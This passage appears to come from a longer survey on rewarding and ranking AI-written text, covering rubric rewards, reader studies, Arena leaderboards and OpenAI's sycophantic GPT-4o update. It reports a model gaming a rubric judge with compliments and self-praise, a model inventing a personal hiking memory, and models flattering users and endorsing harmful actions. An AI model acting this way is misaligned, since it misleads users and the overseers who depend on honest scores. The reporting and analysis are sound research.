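where *b* is the criterion's difficulty and *a* is how sharply it separates good texts from bad ones. Take two invented criteria. "The story has an ending" has a = 0.5 and b = −1, while "the ending changes how the reader sees the opening" has a = 2 and b = 1. As quality rises from 0 to 1, the chance of meeting the first criterion goes from 62% to 73%, and the chance of meeting the second goes from 12% to 50%. Meeting the second is much stronger evidence of a good story, so it earns a larger reward. A separate network predicts *a* and *b* from the wording of the prompt and the criterion. The method requires every criterion to rise with one underlying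 quality, however, and a good writer may break the rule about short sentences on purpose.

Huang and colleagues trained Qwen3-30B-A3B, an open model, on about 5,000 examples. Its score rose from 77.8 to 81.9 on one creative-writing benchmark and from 75.7 to 80.1 on another. Its average over seven benchmarks rose by 5.2 points to 70.5, which put it ahead of DeepSeek-V3, a model with more than 20 times as many parameters. The biggest gain, 13 points, was on Judgemark, which tests how well a model judges writing rather than how well it writes. Without Judgemark, the average gain was 3.9 points.

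Judge models also score the two writing benchmarks, so the results show that a model trained to score well with one judge can score well with others. The team also collected human feedback and acknowledges that the benchmarks did not consistently reflect it.

A version of the model trained only on creativity and empathy lost about 6 points on two tests of following exact instructions. A version trained only on following instructions lost 2.2 points on a test of emotional intelligence. The researchers call this trade-off a seesaw and dealt with it by training on instructions first and creative tasks second.

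### How the model gamed the rubric

Early in training, the model learned to raise its scores without writing better. It opened by complimenting the user on the question and added notes praising its own answer, for example as well structured and comprehensive. Such notes apparently lead a judge to score the answer higher.

The team found these tricks by pulling out answers with suspiciously high rewards and sorting them by pattern. They then wrote a new rubric that checks for the two patterns step by step, with examples of what does and doesn't count. "This is a great question" triggers the check, but "Artificial intelligence is an interesting field" does not, because the compliment has to be about the question. Any answer that triggers the check scores zero, however good the rest of it is. After the team added this rule, the sudden jumps in reward stopped and they could train for longer.

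A filter like this only catches tricks somebody has already noticed. *AMARIS* (2026) has a model revise the rubric repeatedly during training to find new tricks sooner. Its instructions include a sample lesson that a criterion for wit "is prone to sarcasm hacks".

One example that Huang and colleagues offer as a success suggests how much a rubric can miss. They asked the original and trained models, "When in your life have you felt the most alive?" The original model replied that it had no such experiences and suggested some that the user might have had. The trained model described a solo trek in the Swiss Alps. "My body was a symphony of ache," it wrote, and by the end the mountain had become "a companion in the act of becoming". The researchers present this style as plain and less "AI-like", but it reads more like a failure by the standards of the plain-narrative rubric, which calls for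 short sentences and restraint. The story is also untrue, and the rubric has no criterion for truthfulness.

### Two groups of readers, opposite verdicts

Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025), in *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books*, had expert and general readers judge the same texts. They asked 28 writers from leading MFA programmes to imitate 50 celebrated authors, including Han Kang, Salman Rushdie and Margaret Atwood, in excerpts of up to 450 words. GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro got the same brief, with 20 sample passages, a description of the author's style and a detailed outline of what should happen.

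In the second part, the researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o separately on the complete works of 30 of the living authors. They cut the books into short excerpts, had a model describe the content of each, and trained GPT-4o to turn the description back into the excerpt. They left out the passages that the writers had to imitate.

Readers compared a human excerpt with a machine excerpt, without knowing which was which, and chose the one that was better written or closer to the author's style. The readers were the same 28 writers, who never judged their own work, and 516 college graduates without literary training. Three of the writers and about 20 of the graduates judged each pair.

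The paper reports its results as odds ratios, which look more dramatic than the choices behind them. If readers choose the machine's text with probability *p*, the reported ratio is (p / (1 − p))². The experts' ratio of 0.13 for quality therefore means that they chose the machine's text 27% of the time, and the paper's "six- to eight-fold" preference for human writing comes to between 2.5 and 2.8 to 1. Converted in this way, the results are:

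| Share choosing the machine's text | MFA writers | General readers |
|---|---|---|
| Prompted models, style | 29% | 51% |
| Prompted models, quality | 27% | 57% |
| Fine-tuned GPT-4o, style | 74% | 80% |
| Fine-tuned GPT-4o, quality | 58% | 70% |

Experts and general readers disagree about whether the prompted models write better than trained writers. Pooling all the votes gives the experts little weight, because three experts and 19 general readers judged each pair. The machine's text wins 53% of the pooled vote, but it would get 42% if each group counted equally. The pooled result depends on how many of each kind of reader the researcher recruits.

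The experts also agreed with one another more than the general readers did on the quality of the prompted texts, with a kappa of 0.41 compared with 0.08. The experts' kappa is well above what designers reached on any criterion in TASTE, but the experts had an easier task, since one text in each pair came from a machine and often sounded like it. The general readers showed a slight preference over thousands of votes, but one reader's choice barely predicted another's. Their low agreement may reflect varied tastes, as the researchers expected, or quick reading by paid participants.

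Experts marked down prose that sounded machine-written, but general readers mostly didn't. The more confidently Pangram, an AI-text detector, identified a prompted text as machine-written, the less likely experts were to choose it. Clichés explained part of this effect. Pangram flagged 97% of the prompted texts but only 3% of the fine-tuned ones, which lacked these telltale habits and which experts also favoured. Chakrabarty and Dhillon (2026), in *Can Good Writing Be Generative?*, interviewed the writers afterwards and found that some had lost confidence in their own judgement when they learned they had preferred machine-written text.

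The comparison before and after fine-tuning is imperfect because the fine-tuned condition has only 30 machine excerpts, all from GPT-4o, while the prompted condition covers more authors and three models. Everyone worked from a detailed outline, so the experiment tested prose rather than the ability to invent a story, and 450 words is too short to show whether a machine can sustain one. But 28 of the 30 fine-tuned models won more than half of their quality comparisons, so the result doesn't depend on a few authors who are easy to imitate.

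This training used no reward model or rubric, so there was no score to game. The developer chose an author, and the model learned to imitate that author's books, much as Krea's image model learned from hand-picked pictures. The median cost was $81 per author. Choosing examples produced the largest improvement in expert opinion described in this section.

Later tests with general readers had similar results to the first ones. In a *New York Times* quiz that Chakrabarty and colleagues cite, 54% of more than 86,000 readers preferred the machine's passages. *People cannot tell whether short stories are generated by AI* (Arizona Daily Star, 2026) reports a similar outcome in research from Cambridge University Press. According to a Russian news report, *ChatGPT обошёл людей в эксперименте на качество рассказов* (Darth Sahara, 2026), the 1,682 participants found the AI's stories better and more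 engaging, especially when they believed a person had written them. A judge model that scores machine prose higher therefore disagrees with trained writers but sometimes matches the public's preference.

Thais Castello Branco argues in AI Engineer's *Ending AI Slop* (2026) that preference data should record who each rater is and what they like, so that differences in taste don't look like errors. Her company, Taste Labs, sells expert judgements to AI developers and would profit from this advice, but the experiment supports it, because the pooled figure of 53% doesn't show that one group of readers disliked the texts.

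### A good answer that everyone gets

Every score described so far rates one text or compares two. Suppose a developer rewards a collection of 100 stories with the sum of their individual scores. Repeating the highest-scoring story 100 times would maximise that sum. The result would be a bad anthology, but the reward doesn't penalise the repetition because each copy is scored separately.

In *Taste as Infrastructure*, Sood, who builds content-checking tools at the marketing company Typeface, describes a piece that the team had run through all its checks. It was accurate, well structured and in the right tone, but a colleague said it was worse than what they had published before the checks existed. The team had been generating text from a client's brand rules. Sood reports that their biggest improvement came when they let the model write freely and applied the rules afterwards. This is one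 vendor's anecdote, and it includes no figures.

In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) measured how similar language models' answers are to one another. They collected 26,070 requests from real conversations with chatbots, choosing requests that have many good answers, such as writing a motto or a product description. They gave 100 of these to more than 70 models and sampled 50 answers per request from each, at settings that encourage variety. A separate program turned each answer into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. The similarity of two answers is the cosine of the angle between their lists, treated as vectors. It is 1 when the vectors point the same way and near 0 when the answers have nothing in common.

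Across the 25 models the paper examines in detail, the average similarity among a model's 50 answers was above 0.8 in 79% of cases. Different models also gave similar answers, with average similarities of 0.71 to 0.82. Two versions of Qwen produced the same nine words when asked for a motto for a page about success and wealth. DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o, from rival companies in different countries, both began a description of phone cases with "Elevate your iPhone with our". Someone who consults several models for a second opinion may therefore get similar answers from each.

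Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, object that these numbers have no proper baseline. The original paper compared them with the similarity between answers to unrelated requests, which have little in common. Even two different ideas for the same motto will share a topic, a length and a format. When Schaeffer and colleagues compared answers to the same request that expressed different ideas, 20% to 32% of the pairs still had a similarity above 0.8. Much of the measured similarity therefore comes from answering the same request, but not all of it, since the original pairs exceeded 0.8 two to three times as often. Neither team collected answers from people, so nobody knows how similar 50 human mottos would be.

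The reply also re-examines the original paper's best-known example, a request for a metaphor about time. Jiang and colleagues reported that the answers formed two main groups, one comparing time to a river and the other to a weaver. Schaeffer and colleagues collected 750 new answers from 15 more recent models and had Claude Fable 5 label what each compared time to. Rivers appeared in 80.5% of them and weavers in 13.6%. In Jiang and colleagues' data, the figures were 90.2% and 3.3%. River metaphors therefore dominated both datasets, which makes the example more repetitive than Jiang and colleagues had thought. Time was also among the least varied of the 12 topics in the reply, so the example is unusually favourable to the original paper's case.

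"Time is a river" would score well on any sensible rubric for a metaphor about time, because it is clear and not clumsy. Its fault is that four in five users receive it, which a rubric can't detect when it scores each response separately.

Scoring may also contribute to the sameness. Jiang and colleagues asked 25 people to rate each of 750 answers and another 25 to compare each of 500 pairs. Scores from reward models and judge models matched the human averages less well among answers of similar quality and among answers that divided the raters. Part of this is statistical, because nearly equal human averages leave little for any scorer to predict. But a reward model still gives those answers different scores, so training can favour one of them. The paper doesn't establish that this caused the repetition it found, which could equally come from shared training data.

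A developer can add a reward term for differences within a batch, as Krea did for images, but this requires a way to measure difference. Embedding similarity doesn't distinguish shared ideas from shared topics, as the dispute shows. An alternative is to label the stories. *Improving Diversity in LLM Short Story Generation* labels them by genre, style and tone, but its human annotators agreed least on those items.

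An easier remedy for users is to change the prompt, which Schaeffer and colleagues found reliably increased the measured variety. The models could already produce other metaphors for time, including a glacier, a pickpocket and a candle, but most of the rarer ones appeared only in the 132 of 750 answers that offered several metaphors. When a model gave a single metaphor, it used the river 85% of the time.

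## Public votes on chatbot answers

Arena is a website that ranks AI models by public vote. Its users compare answers to their own questions, whereas readers in the writing experiments compared texts that researchers had chosen. Researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, launched the site in 2023 as Chatbot Arena. It later became LMArena, and on 28 January 2026 it announced its present name. By then, according to Arena, it had more than 5 million monthly users in 150 countries.

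On Arena, a visitor types a prompt and sees answers from two unnamed models side by side. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026) lists the four possible votes: A is better, B is better, tie, or both are bad. The site picks the models and reveals their names only after the vote. According to Arena's *FAQ*, votes don't count if the voter already knows the names.

Arena turns the votes into strengths with the Bradley-Terry model and reports them on a scale borrowed from chess, where a lead of 400 points means odds of 10 to 1:

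P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^((score of B − score of A) / 400))

The top models' scores are very close. IT之家's *AI大模型周榜* (2026), a weekly summary from a Chinese technology site, gives the text ranking for early September. Claude Fable 5 led with 1507 points, give or take 5, from 27,189 votes, and all of the top ten had at least 1492. A model with a 15-point lead would win about 52% of votes, excluding ties. The range across a whole ranking is much wider. Scores for the 200 models on LLM Reference's *Chatbot Arena* page run from 1528 to 953, and the first model would beat the last about 96% of the time.

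### What a voter can notice

A vote can reflect an answer's tone, clarity and apparent helpfulness. In *Chatbot Arena*, Chiang, Zheng and colleagues (2024) found that votes on the site of that name agreed well with those of expert raters. The site had collected about 240,000 votes by then.

Public votes are less useful for detecting errors that voters don't notice, and voters aren't required to check the answers. Someone who asks how many r's there are in "strawberry" can count them, but someone who asks when a local museum opened probably doesn't know, and may prefer a confident paragraph with the wrong year to a short answer that admits uncertainty.

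In *Style Over Substance*, Wu and Aji had crowd workers, experts and language models rate answers that contained deliberate flaws. Answers with factual errors got better ratings than answers that were too short or had grammatical mistakes.

### Style control

In 2024 many people wondered why GPT-4o mini, a small and cheap model, ranked so high on the site, and why Claude ranked so low. LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024), a post from the group that then ran the site, traced much of this to length and formatting. Voters tended to choose the longer answer, a tendency known as length bias. The group's remedy, called style control, adds a term for style to the ranking model:

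log-odds that A wins = b_A − b_B + g × (style_A − style_B)

The log-odds are the natural logarithm of the odds. The b's are the two models' strengths, and g measures how much voters favour the style feature. A program fits the b's and g to the votes together, and it can separate strength from style because a model's answers vary in length. If a model won as often with its short answers as with its long ones, g would be near zero.

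The real version has four such terms, for length in tokens and for the numbers of headings, bold passages and lists. Each uses the difference between the answers divided by their sum. Answers of 520 and 500 tokens differ by 20/1020, or 0.02, while answers of 40 and 20 tokens differ by 20/60, or 0.33. LMSYS then rescales each feature so that one unit is one standard deviation, which makes the coefficients comparable:

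| Terms in the model | Length | Lists | Headings | Bold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All four | 0.249 | 0.031 | 0.024 | 0.019 |
| Formatting only | – | 0.111 | 0.044 | 0.056 |
| Length only | 0.267 | – | – | – |

Length affects votes far more than the other features do. Lists appear more than three times as important when the model has no term for length, presumably because long answers contain more lists, so the list term picks up the effect of length.

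Suppose model A beats model B in 60% of votes. The odds are 1.5 to 1, so the log-odds are 0.405, or a lead of 70 points on Arena's scale. But A's answers are typically 600 tokens long and B's 300, a difference of 0.33 relative to their combined length. If that equals one standard deviation, length accounts for 0.249 of the log-odds. The remaining 0.156 is a lead of 27 points, so A would be expected to win 54% of votes if the answers were equally long.

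These are the changes in rank when LMSYS controlled for all four features. "Hard prompts" are a more demanding subset.

| Model | All prompts | Hard prompts |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-4o-latest | 1 → 1 | 1 → 1 |
| GPT-4o (May 2024) | 5 → 2 | 2 → 3 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 6 → 4 | 2 → 1 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 6 → 6 | 4 → 3 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 16 → 10 | 14 → 7 |
| Grok-2 | 2 → 5 | 2 → 4 |
| GPT-4o mini | 6 → 11 | 4 → 11 |
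| Grok-2 mini | 6 → 18 | 5 → 13 |

Small models fell furthest, while the post describes Llama 3.1 405B as rising substantially, though it stayed sixth overall and gained one place on hard prompts. Claude 3 Opus rose to 14th when LMSYS controlled for length alone and to 8th when it controlled for formatting alone, so the model's plain formatting had probably lost it more votes than its brevity. Many models had scores close enough to share a rank, and a modest change in score could move a model several places.

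### When formatting is part of the quality

Numbered steps make installation instructions easier to follow, and an answer to a maths problem may be long because it shows the working. LMSYS raises this objection itself. If better models also write longer answers, the regression can attribute some of their quality to length and rank them too low.

One defence of style control is that it estimates how models would compare if their answers had the same length and formatting, without treating length as worthless. Readers can still look at the uncontrolled ranking. A ranking that rewards padding also lets developers raise a model's position without making its answers more accurate. This is a good reason to publish the controlled ranking, but it doesn't show that the correction is the right size. To find that out, researchers would have to show voters the same content in randomly assigned formats.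 LMSYS said it hoped to run trials like this.

The right correction also depends on the task. In August 2025, Arena found that style affected votes differently when models answered with web search, and it turned off style control for that ranking, according to its *Leaderboard Changelog*.

The method also works for other influences on voters. LMArena's *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* adds the number of emojis and the emotional tone of the answer, from very negative to very positive. LMArena notes the same weakness, since a positive tone may accompany a better answer.

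In 2026 the site began turning a tenth of its ordinary one-model chats into battles partway through. Voters in these battles favoured the answer on the left, much as judge models often favour the first image. They also favoured models from the same company as the model they had been talking to. Arena added a term for each bias.

### Llama 4 Maverick

A high rank is valuable to a developer. Willison (2025) wrote in *Understanding the recent criticism of the Chatbot Arena* that people were judging billions of dollars of investment by the Arena's scores.

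When Meta released its Llama 4 models in April 2025, it reported a score of 1417 for "an experimental chat version" of Llama 4 Maverick, in an announcement quoted by Willison. This put it second on the LMArena leaderboard, behind Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. The downloadable model was different, and users soon noticed that it lacked the expressive, emoji-filled answers of the leaderboard version, according to Digital Watch's *LMArena tightens rules after Llama 4 incident*.

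LMArena then tested the downloadable model. It ranked below older models such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, coming 32nd according to a post quoted in Tech Edition's *Meta’s plain Maverick AI model falls behind in benchmark rankings*.

Meta spokesperson Ashley Gabriel described the version on the leaderboard as "a chat optimized version we experimented with that also performs well on LMArena", in a statement reproduced in thevergetoday's *Meta llama 4 maverick benchmarks gaming*. Meta had labelled this version experimental, but a reader could easily have assumed that the score belonged to the publicly available model.

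LMArena replied, in a statement that Willison reproduces, that Meta's reading of its policy "did not match what we expect from model providers". It said Meta should have made clear that it had customised the model to appeal to human preference. LMArena published more than 2,000 of the model's battles so that people could see what voters had preferred, and promised to update its rules.

The Decoder reported that the experimental version dropped only from second to fifth with style control on. Length and formatting therefore explain little of the gap to 32nd place. Emojis and a chatty tone, which the four terms don't measure, may explain more, but the two versions could also have differed in other ways.

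The released model ranked 15th of 101 models at release on an Epoch AI index that combines many benchmarks, according to the research group's *Llama 4 Maverick* page. Its 32nd place in the public vote therefore does not show that it was poor at everything. The two lists contain different models, so the ranks are only roughly comparable.

### The Leaderboard Illusion

Later that month, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) argued in *The Leaderboard Illusion* that the problem went well beyond one model. They combined several data sources covering 2 million battles, 243 models and 42 providers between January 2024 and April 2025. Many of the researchers worked at Cohere, whose models compete on the site, and they disclose this.

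The site's public data left out tests of unreleased models, so the researchers collected 5,800 battles from the site between January and March 2025 and asked the anonymous models who had made them. Models can get this wrong, so the counts are approximate. The researchers found 27 private variants from Meta in the period before Llama 4's release and 10 from Google, but none from academic labs. Meta's total was 43 when they included the separate ranking for models that read images. A company could test many variants and publish only the score of the one it released.

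Their other main complaint was unequal access to data. A company whose models appear in more battles sees more of the prompts that voters use. They estimated that OpenAI had received 20.4% of the data and Google 19.2%, while 83 models with downloadable weights had together received 29.7%. On some days, a single model from OpenAI or Google took part in 34% of battles, compared with a daily high of 3.3% for the small company Reka.

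To test how useful such data is for training, the researchers trained three copies of a 7-billion-parameter model on mixtures containing 0%, 30% and 70% Arena data. They compared each copy with Llama 3.1 8B on ArenaHard, a set of 500 prompts taken from the site, with GPT-4o as the judge. The copies won 23.5%, 42.7% and 49.9% of the comparisons, respectively. On MMLU, a general knowledge test, they scored 66.5%, 64.4% and 65.9%, so the extra Arena data had not made them more knowledgeable. It may have taught them to handle the site's unusual mix of requests, which in one sample of 33,000 included dozens of questions about *Star Trek* and none about Chaucer.

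The researchers also found that 205 of the 243 models had almost stopped appearing in battles, though the site officially listed only 47 as retired. This can distort the ranking because the Bradley-Terry model uses shared opponents to compare models that never meet, and prompts change over time. The share of prompts in languages other than English rose from 23.9% to 43.5% in under two years. A retired model that is good at Russian cannot win the votes that would now raise its score.

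Arena disputed much of this. It said that any company could test as many variants as the site had room for, that large labs tested more because they built more, and that it had published its policy on unreleased models in March 2024. It had helped Cohere itself test nine models in 2025. It also objected that ArenaHard uses a judge model, so the training experiment had not measured a gain in human votes. The objection is fair, although the researchers cite a 98.6% correlation between ArenaHard results and the site's own ranking.

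Arena's dispute with the paper over the share of open models was mostly about definitions. Arena put the share at 40.9% and criticised the paper for a figure of 8.8%. The paper's figure is 8.9%, and it covers only fully open-source models. Adding the paper's 29.7% for other downloadable models gives 38.6%.

### Publishing the best of several equal variants

Private testing can raise a score even if all the variants are equally good. This is the winner's curse again, with the luck coming from who voted and what they asked. For a model that wins about half of *v* votes, the standard error of its log-odds is about 2/√v. One unit of log-odds is 174 points, so the error is about 11 points after 1,000 votes and 6 after 3,000. If a company publishes the highest score among several equal variants, that score will on average be too high by this many points:

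| Variants tested | 1,000 votes each | 3,000 votes each |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 6 | 4 |
| 10 | 17 | 10 |
| 27 | 22 | 13 |
| 50 | 25 | 14 |

With 27 variants and 1,000 votes each, luck alone adds more than the 15 points that separated first place from tenth in September 2026.

Singh and colleagues submitted two identical copies of one of Cohere's models to Arena. The copies scored 1052 and 1069, and four other models ranked between them. Arena replied that the margins of error overlapped, so the difference was within the expected noise. That is correct, but a developer who can publish only the higher score still benefits from the noise.

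The two sides also disagreed about the size of the effect. The paper gives about 50 points for 20 variants in one place and about 100 points for 10 variants in another. Both figures come from a simulation, and Arena pointed out that they depend on how much the researchers assumed the variants' scores would differ. Arena's own estimate was about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, close to the 14 in the table.

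Arena added that the advantage disappears as new votes arrive. If a variant's score is 22 points too high by luck after 1,000 votes, and it then collects 9,000 more, its combined score will be only about 2 points too high. By then, though, the developer has already used the first score in its launch announcement.

Fresh votes remove only the luck in a variant's score, and real variants differ in how much voters like them. Singh and colleagues also submitted two versions of a larger model that had both looked like good candidates in Cohere's own tests. The versions scored 1097 and 1059, a gap probably too large to be chance alone. Arena considers it good that testing helps companies find their best models, but a company that picks from 27 variants this way is choosing the one that Arena's voters like most. This is best-of-*n* sampling with whole models in place of single outputs. If voters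 like the chosen model for its emojis, it will keep winning votes for them, and its score will not fall as new votes come in.

### How the ranking works in 2026

Arena changed some of its rules in response to the two disputes. The policy that Arena (2026) updated in April requires a company that puts a model on the site before release to confirm in writing that it will release the identical model. If the released version differs, Arena removes the model from the ranking until it can retest the model. A score from before release counts as "preliminary" until enough new votes arrive. Arena also keeps a public list of models it has retired from battles.

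Companies can still test several unreleased variants, with no fixed limit, and Arena still gives them the results privately. Singh and colleagues had asked Arena to publish the score of every variant and suggested a limit of three at a time. Each model needs at least 1,000 votes to get a score and usually receives more.

Before computing the ranking, Arena removes votes from people with statistically abnormal voting patterns, some repeated prompts, and conversations where the user tried to make a model reveal its identity. It gives less weight to pairings that occur very often. Style control is on by default in the text ranking. Next to each rank, Arena shows the best and worst rank the model could plausibly have, given the uncertainty in the scores.

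The site has also become a large business. *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses* (Constantin, 2026) reports that every major lab uses the ranking and that paid evaluations were bringing in $100 million a year by June. In October, investors valued the company at $3.1 billion, according to *短短10个月几乎翻倍，AI模型评测平台Arena估值升至31亿美元* (IT之家, 2026). Some of the labs it ranks are therefore also its paying customers. The company has a reason to keep them happy, but also to protect the ranking's reputation, because its evaluations would be worth little if people stopped trusting the ranking.

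Arena no longer relies only on votes. In June it added a ranking of agents, which are models that carry out tasks over many steps. The ranking is based on signals such as whether users download the resulting files, express disapproval or ask for another attempt. In October Arena added an Alignment Index, which covers failures that a voter could easily miss, such as taking unauthorised actions or falsely reporting that a task is finished.

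These signals are proxies too, and Arena has had to correct some of them. Its "steerability" score originally measured whether a model fixed a mistake right after the user pointed it out, so a model had more chances to earn credit if it made more mistakes, and earned none if it got everything right the first time. Since 30 September the score has covered every turn that Arena can judge, so a model also gets credit when the user has nothing to correct.

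## User approval and playful style as training rewards in ChatGPT

Arena's votes change a model only if a developer trains on them or uses them to choose between versions. ChatGPT's own users can click a thumbs-up or thumbs-down below each answer. In April 2025, OpenAI used those clicks directly as a reward in training an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model. The new version flattered people so much that OpenAI withdrew it within days. Researchers call this sycophancy, meaning excessive agreement with users or praise for them.

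A year later, OpenAI traced a stranger habit to another reward. Its models had begun to mention goblins.

### The April 2025 update

OpenAI began releasing the update on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day (OpenAI, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, 2025). Users soon complained. In the *New York Times* investigation *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) describe one who asked, as a joke, whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea. ChatGPT replied that it "has potential". Other answers were more worrying, and OpenAI acknowledged that the model had validated people's doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

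By Sunday OpenAI had decided the behaviour was unacceptable. It changed the system prompt that night to reduce the flattery, and on Monday it began restoring an earlier version of the model, which took about 24 hours. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, a short explanation OpenAI published that Tuesday.

OpenAI described the restored version as more balanced, but it was not free of sycophancy. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that it was a March update known internally as GG, and that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had described "the last couple of" updates as too sycophantic. OpenAI kept GG because it didn't want to lose the update's gains in maths, science and coding.

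### How a new reward can outweigh an old one

OpenAI fine-tunes ChatGPT's models on good answers, then uses reinforcement learning with several rewards, which cover whether answers are correct, helpful, safe and liked by users. The April update added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. OpenAI believes that this and other changes weakened its primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check". It doesn't say what the primary signal measures or how much weight each reward had.

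Suppose a user shares a weak business plan, and the model can give a candid answer or a flattering one. The primary reward scores the candid answer 0.8 and the flattering one 0.6, while the thumbs reward scores them 0.4 and 0.9.

| Weight on the thumbs reward | Candid answer | Flattering answer |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.72 | 0.66 |
| 40% | 0.64 | 0.72 |

The primary reward is still higher for the candid answer in both rows, but in the second row it no longer determines which answer the trained model gives more often. If the starting model gives each answer equally often and the penalty weight λ is 0.05, the trained model gives the candid answer about three times as often as the flattering one in the first row, but the flattering answer about five times as often as the candid one in the second.

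The update also changed how the model used memory and added fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI thinks the combination may have shifted the model away from candid answers. In a hypothetical case where the candid answer leads by 0.2 and each of three changes reduces that lead by 0.08, a test of any single change still shows a lead of 0.12. With all three, the candid answer is behind by 0.04.

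OpenAI had reason to want users' ratings, since a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. A thumbs-up is harder to interpret because the user may be rewarding a correct answer or a compliment. In its first post, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully considered how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time.

### Why the tests looked good

Before a release, OpenAI runs offline tests of maths, coding, personality and general usefulness on fixed sets of prompts. The April version did well on these tests. The safety tests that could block a release dealt mostly with malicious users, and none of the tests required for release measured sycophancy. Hill and Valentino-DeVries note that OpenAI's published rules for model behaviour already discouraged sycophancy, and that its competitor Anthropic had built a test for it in 2022.

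OpenAI then gave the new version to a small number of users in an A/B test, and they seemed to like it. The test measured thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, side-by-side preferences, and how much people used ChatGPT. A model that had learned to earn thumbs-up clicks would earn more of them, so the test could show that the training had worked as designed but was a poor check on whether the design was right.

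OpenAI also used approval to choose which version to release. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that engineers made many versions and kept the handful with the highest scores for intelligence and safety. A version called HH clearly won the A/B test. Users preferred its answers and were more likely to come back each day, according to four employees. Approval therefore influenced the model twice, first as a reward and then as a reason to pick HH. Similarly, an aesthetic score can filter an image model's training data and then reward its output.

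OpenAI asks experienced staff to talk to each new model, an exercise it calls a "vibe check", and some of them said that the model felt slightly off. OpenAI says that testers didn't explicitly flag sycophancy and that some were more concerned about tone and style. Three employees, however, told the newspaper that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had set up a Slack channel to discuss the sycophancy. Both accounts could be true if the discussion never became a formal finding, but the difference matters because ignoring a specific warning is harder to excuse than ignoring a vague one.

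OpenAI had to choose between good numbers and a few people's impressions, and it released the model. It later called this "the wrong call".

The A/B test may still have been right about the average user, since the complaints came from the most vocal users and many others may have liked HH. It is also possible that people enjoy compliments at first but tire of them with repetition, which a test that counts clicks on single answers would mostly miss. OpenAI published no results from the A/B test, so nobody outside the company can check either explanation.

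### Experiments on flattering advice

Randomised experiments provide better evidence that people prefer flattery even when its effects are bad. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) reported two such experiments, with 1,604 participants. The version that *Science* published under the same title in March 2026 added a third, bringing the total to 2,405 participants.

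Researchers first measured how often 11 language models, including GPT-4o, endorsed what a user had done or planned to do. Human advisers endorsed the user's action in 39% of 3,027 requests for advice, and the models' average was 48 percentage points higher. The models sided with the poster in 51% of 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly, although the forum had judged all of these posters to be in the wrong. The models also endorsed 47% of 6,560 statements about harmful or dishonest actions.

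The paper's summary says that AI affirmed users "49% more often than humans". This appears to be a difference in percentage points, not a relative increase. A relative increase can't be calculated for the Reddit posts because the human rate there is zero by construction.

The Decoder quotes one of the answers, to someone who had hung their rubbish on a tree in a park with no bins and asked whether that was wrong. GPT-4o told the person, "Your intention to clean up after yourselves is commendable." The top-voted human reply explained that visitors are supposed to take their rubbish home.

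In the first two experiments, participants imagined themselves in a conflict taken from the forum, in which readers had judged their side to be wrong. They then read a reply that either endorsed or disapproved of their behaviour. The first experiment also varied the reply's tone, from warm and human-like to neutral and machine-like. In the second, the researchers told some participants that a person had written the reply and others that an AI had. In the third experiment, 800 people recalled a real conflict of their own and discussed it over eight turns with a chatbot set up to be either flattering or critical. The flattering version endorsed people's actions about as often as commercial models do.

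The table shows the estimated effect of the flattering replies compared with the critical ones, in points on a scale from 1 to 7.

| Participants' rating | Imagined conflict, tone varied | Imagined conflict, source varied | Own conflict, live chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| How right they were | +2.07 | +1.55 | +1.03 |
| Willingness to repair the relationship | −1.34 | −1.04 | −0.49 |
| Quality of the reply | +0.64 | +0.90 | +0.46 |
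| Willingness to ask the same adviser again | +0.83 | +0.96 | +0.61 |

A reward model trained on the quality ratings would learn to score the flattering replies higher, and a company that tracked return visits would see those visits rise too. People who received flattering replies became surer of themselves and less willing to apologise. In letters to the other person, 75% of participants who had received critical replies apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had received flattering ones. The flattering replies were also less likely to mention how the other person might see things.

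Cheng and colleagues tried neutral replies, but people often read them as approval, so the experiments had no neutral condition. The gap between the two groups therefore combines the effects of flattery and criticism, and some of the difference in quality ratings may come from annoyance at being criticized. This matters little for the argument about training, since the flattering reply gets the higher score either way, but it matters more for estimating the size of the harm.

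The word "worse" is also better supported for the imagined conflicts than for the real ones. Nobody had judged who was at fault in the participants' own conflicts, which the researchers chose to be ambiguous and fairly minor, so some participants may have been right not to apologise. The researchers measured intentions immediately afterwards, not what people did later, and all the participants lived in the United States.

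Changing the tone had no significant effect on how right people felt or how willing they were to make amends. Removing the gushing language but leaving the agreement would probably not have fixed the problem. Style control, which helps with padded answers on Arena, would not help either.

Training a model to sound warm can change what it says. *Verbal Tics in Frontier Language Models* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026) reviews an experiment in which Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher fine-tuned five models to be warmer. Error rates on consequential questions rose by 10 to 30 percentage points, and the models affirmed false beliefs more often, especially when the user sounded sad. Their scores on standard benchmarks did not fall, so OpenAI's offline tests could likewise have missed a change in GPT-4o.

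### What OpenAI changed

After the withdrawal, OpenAI promised to add sycophancy tests to its release process and to let behaviour and personality problems block a release, as safety problems could. It committed to blocking releases based on imperfect measurements or testers' impressions, even when A/B tests looked good. It also said it would give more weight to hands-on testing, sometimes let volunteers try a model early, and announce even small updates along with their known limitations. It would change how it used feedback so that long-term satisfaction counted heavily.

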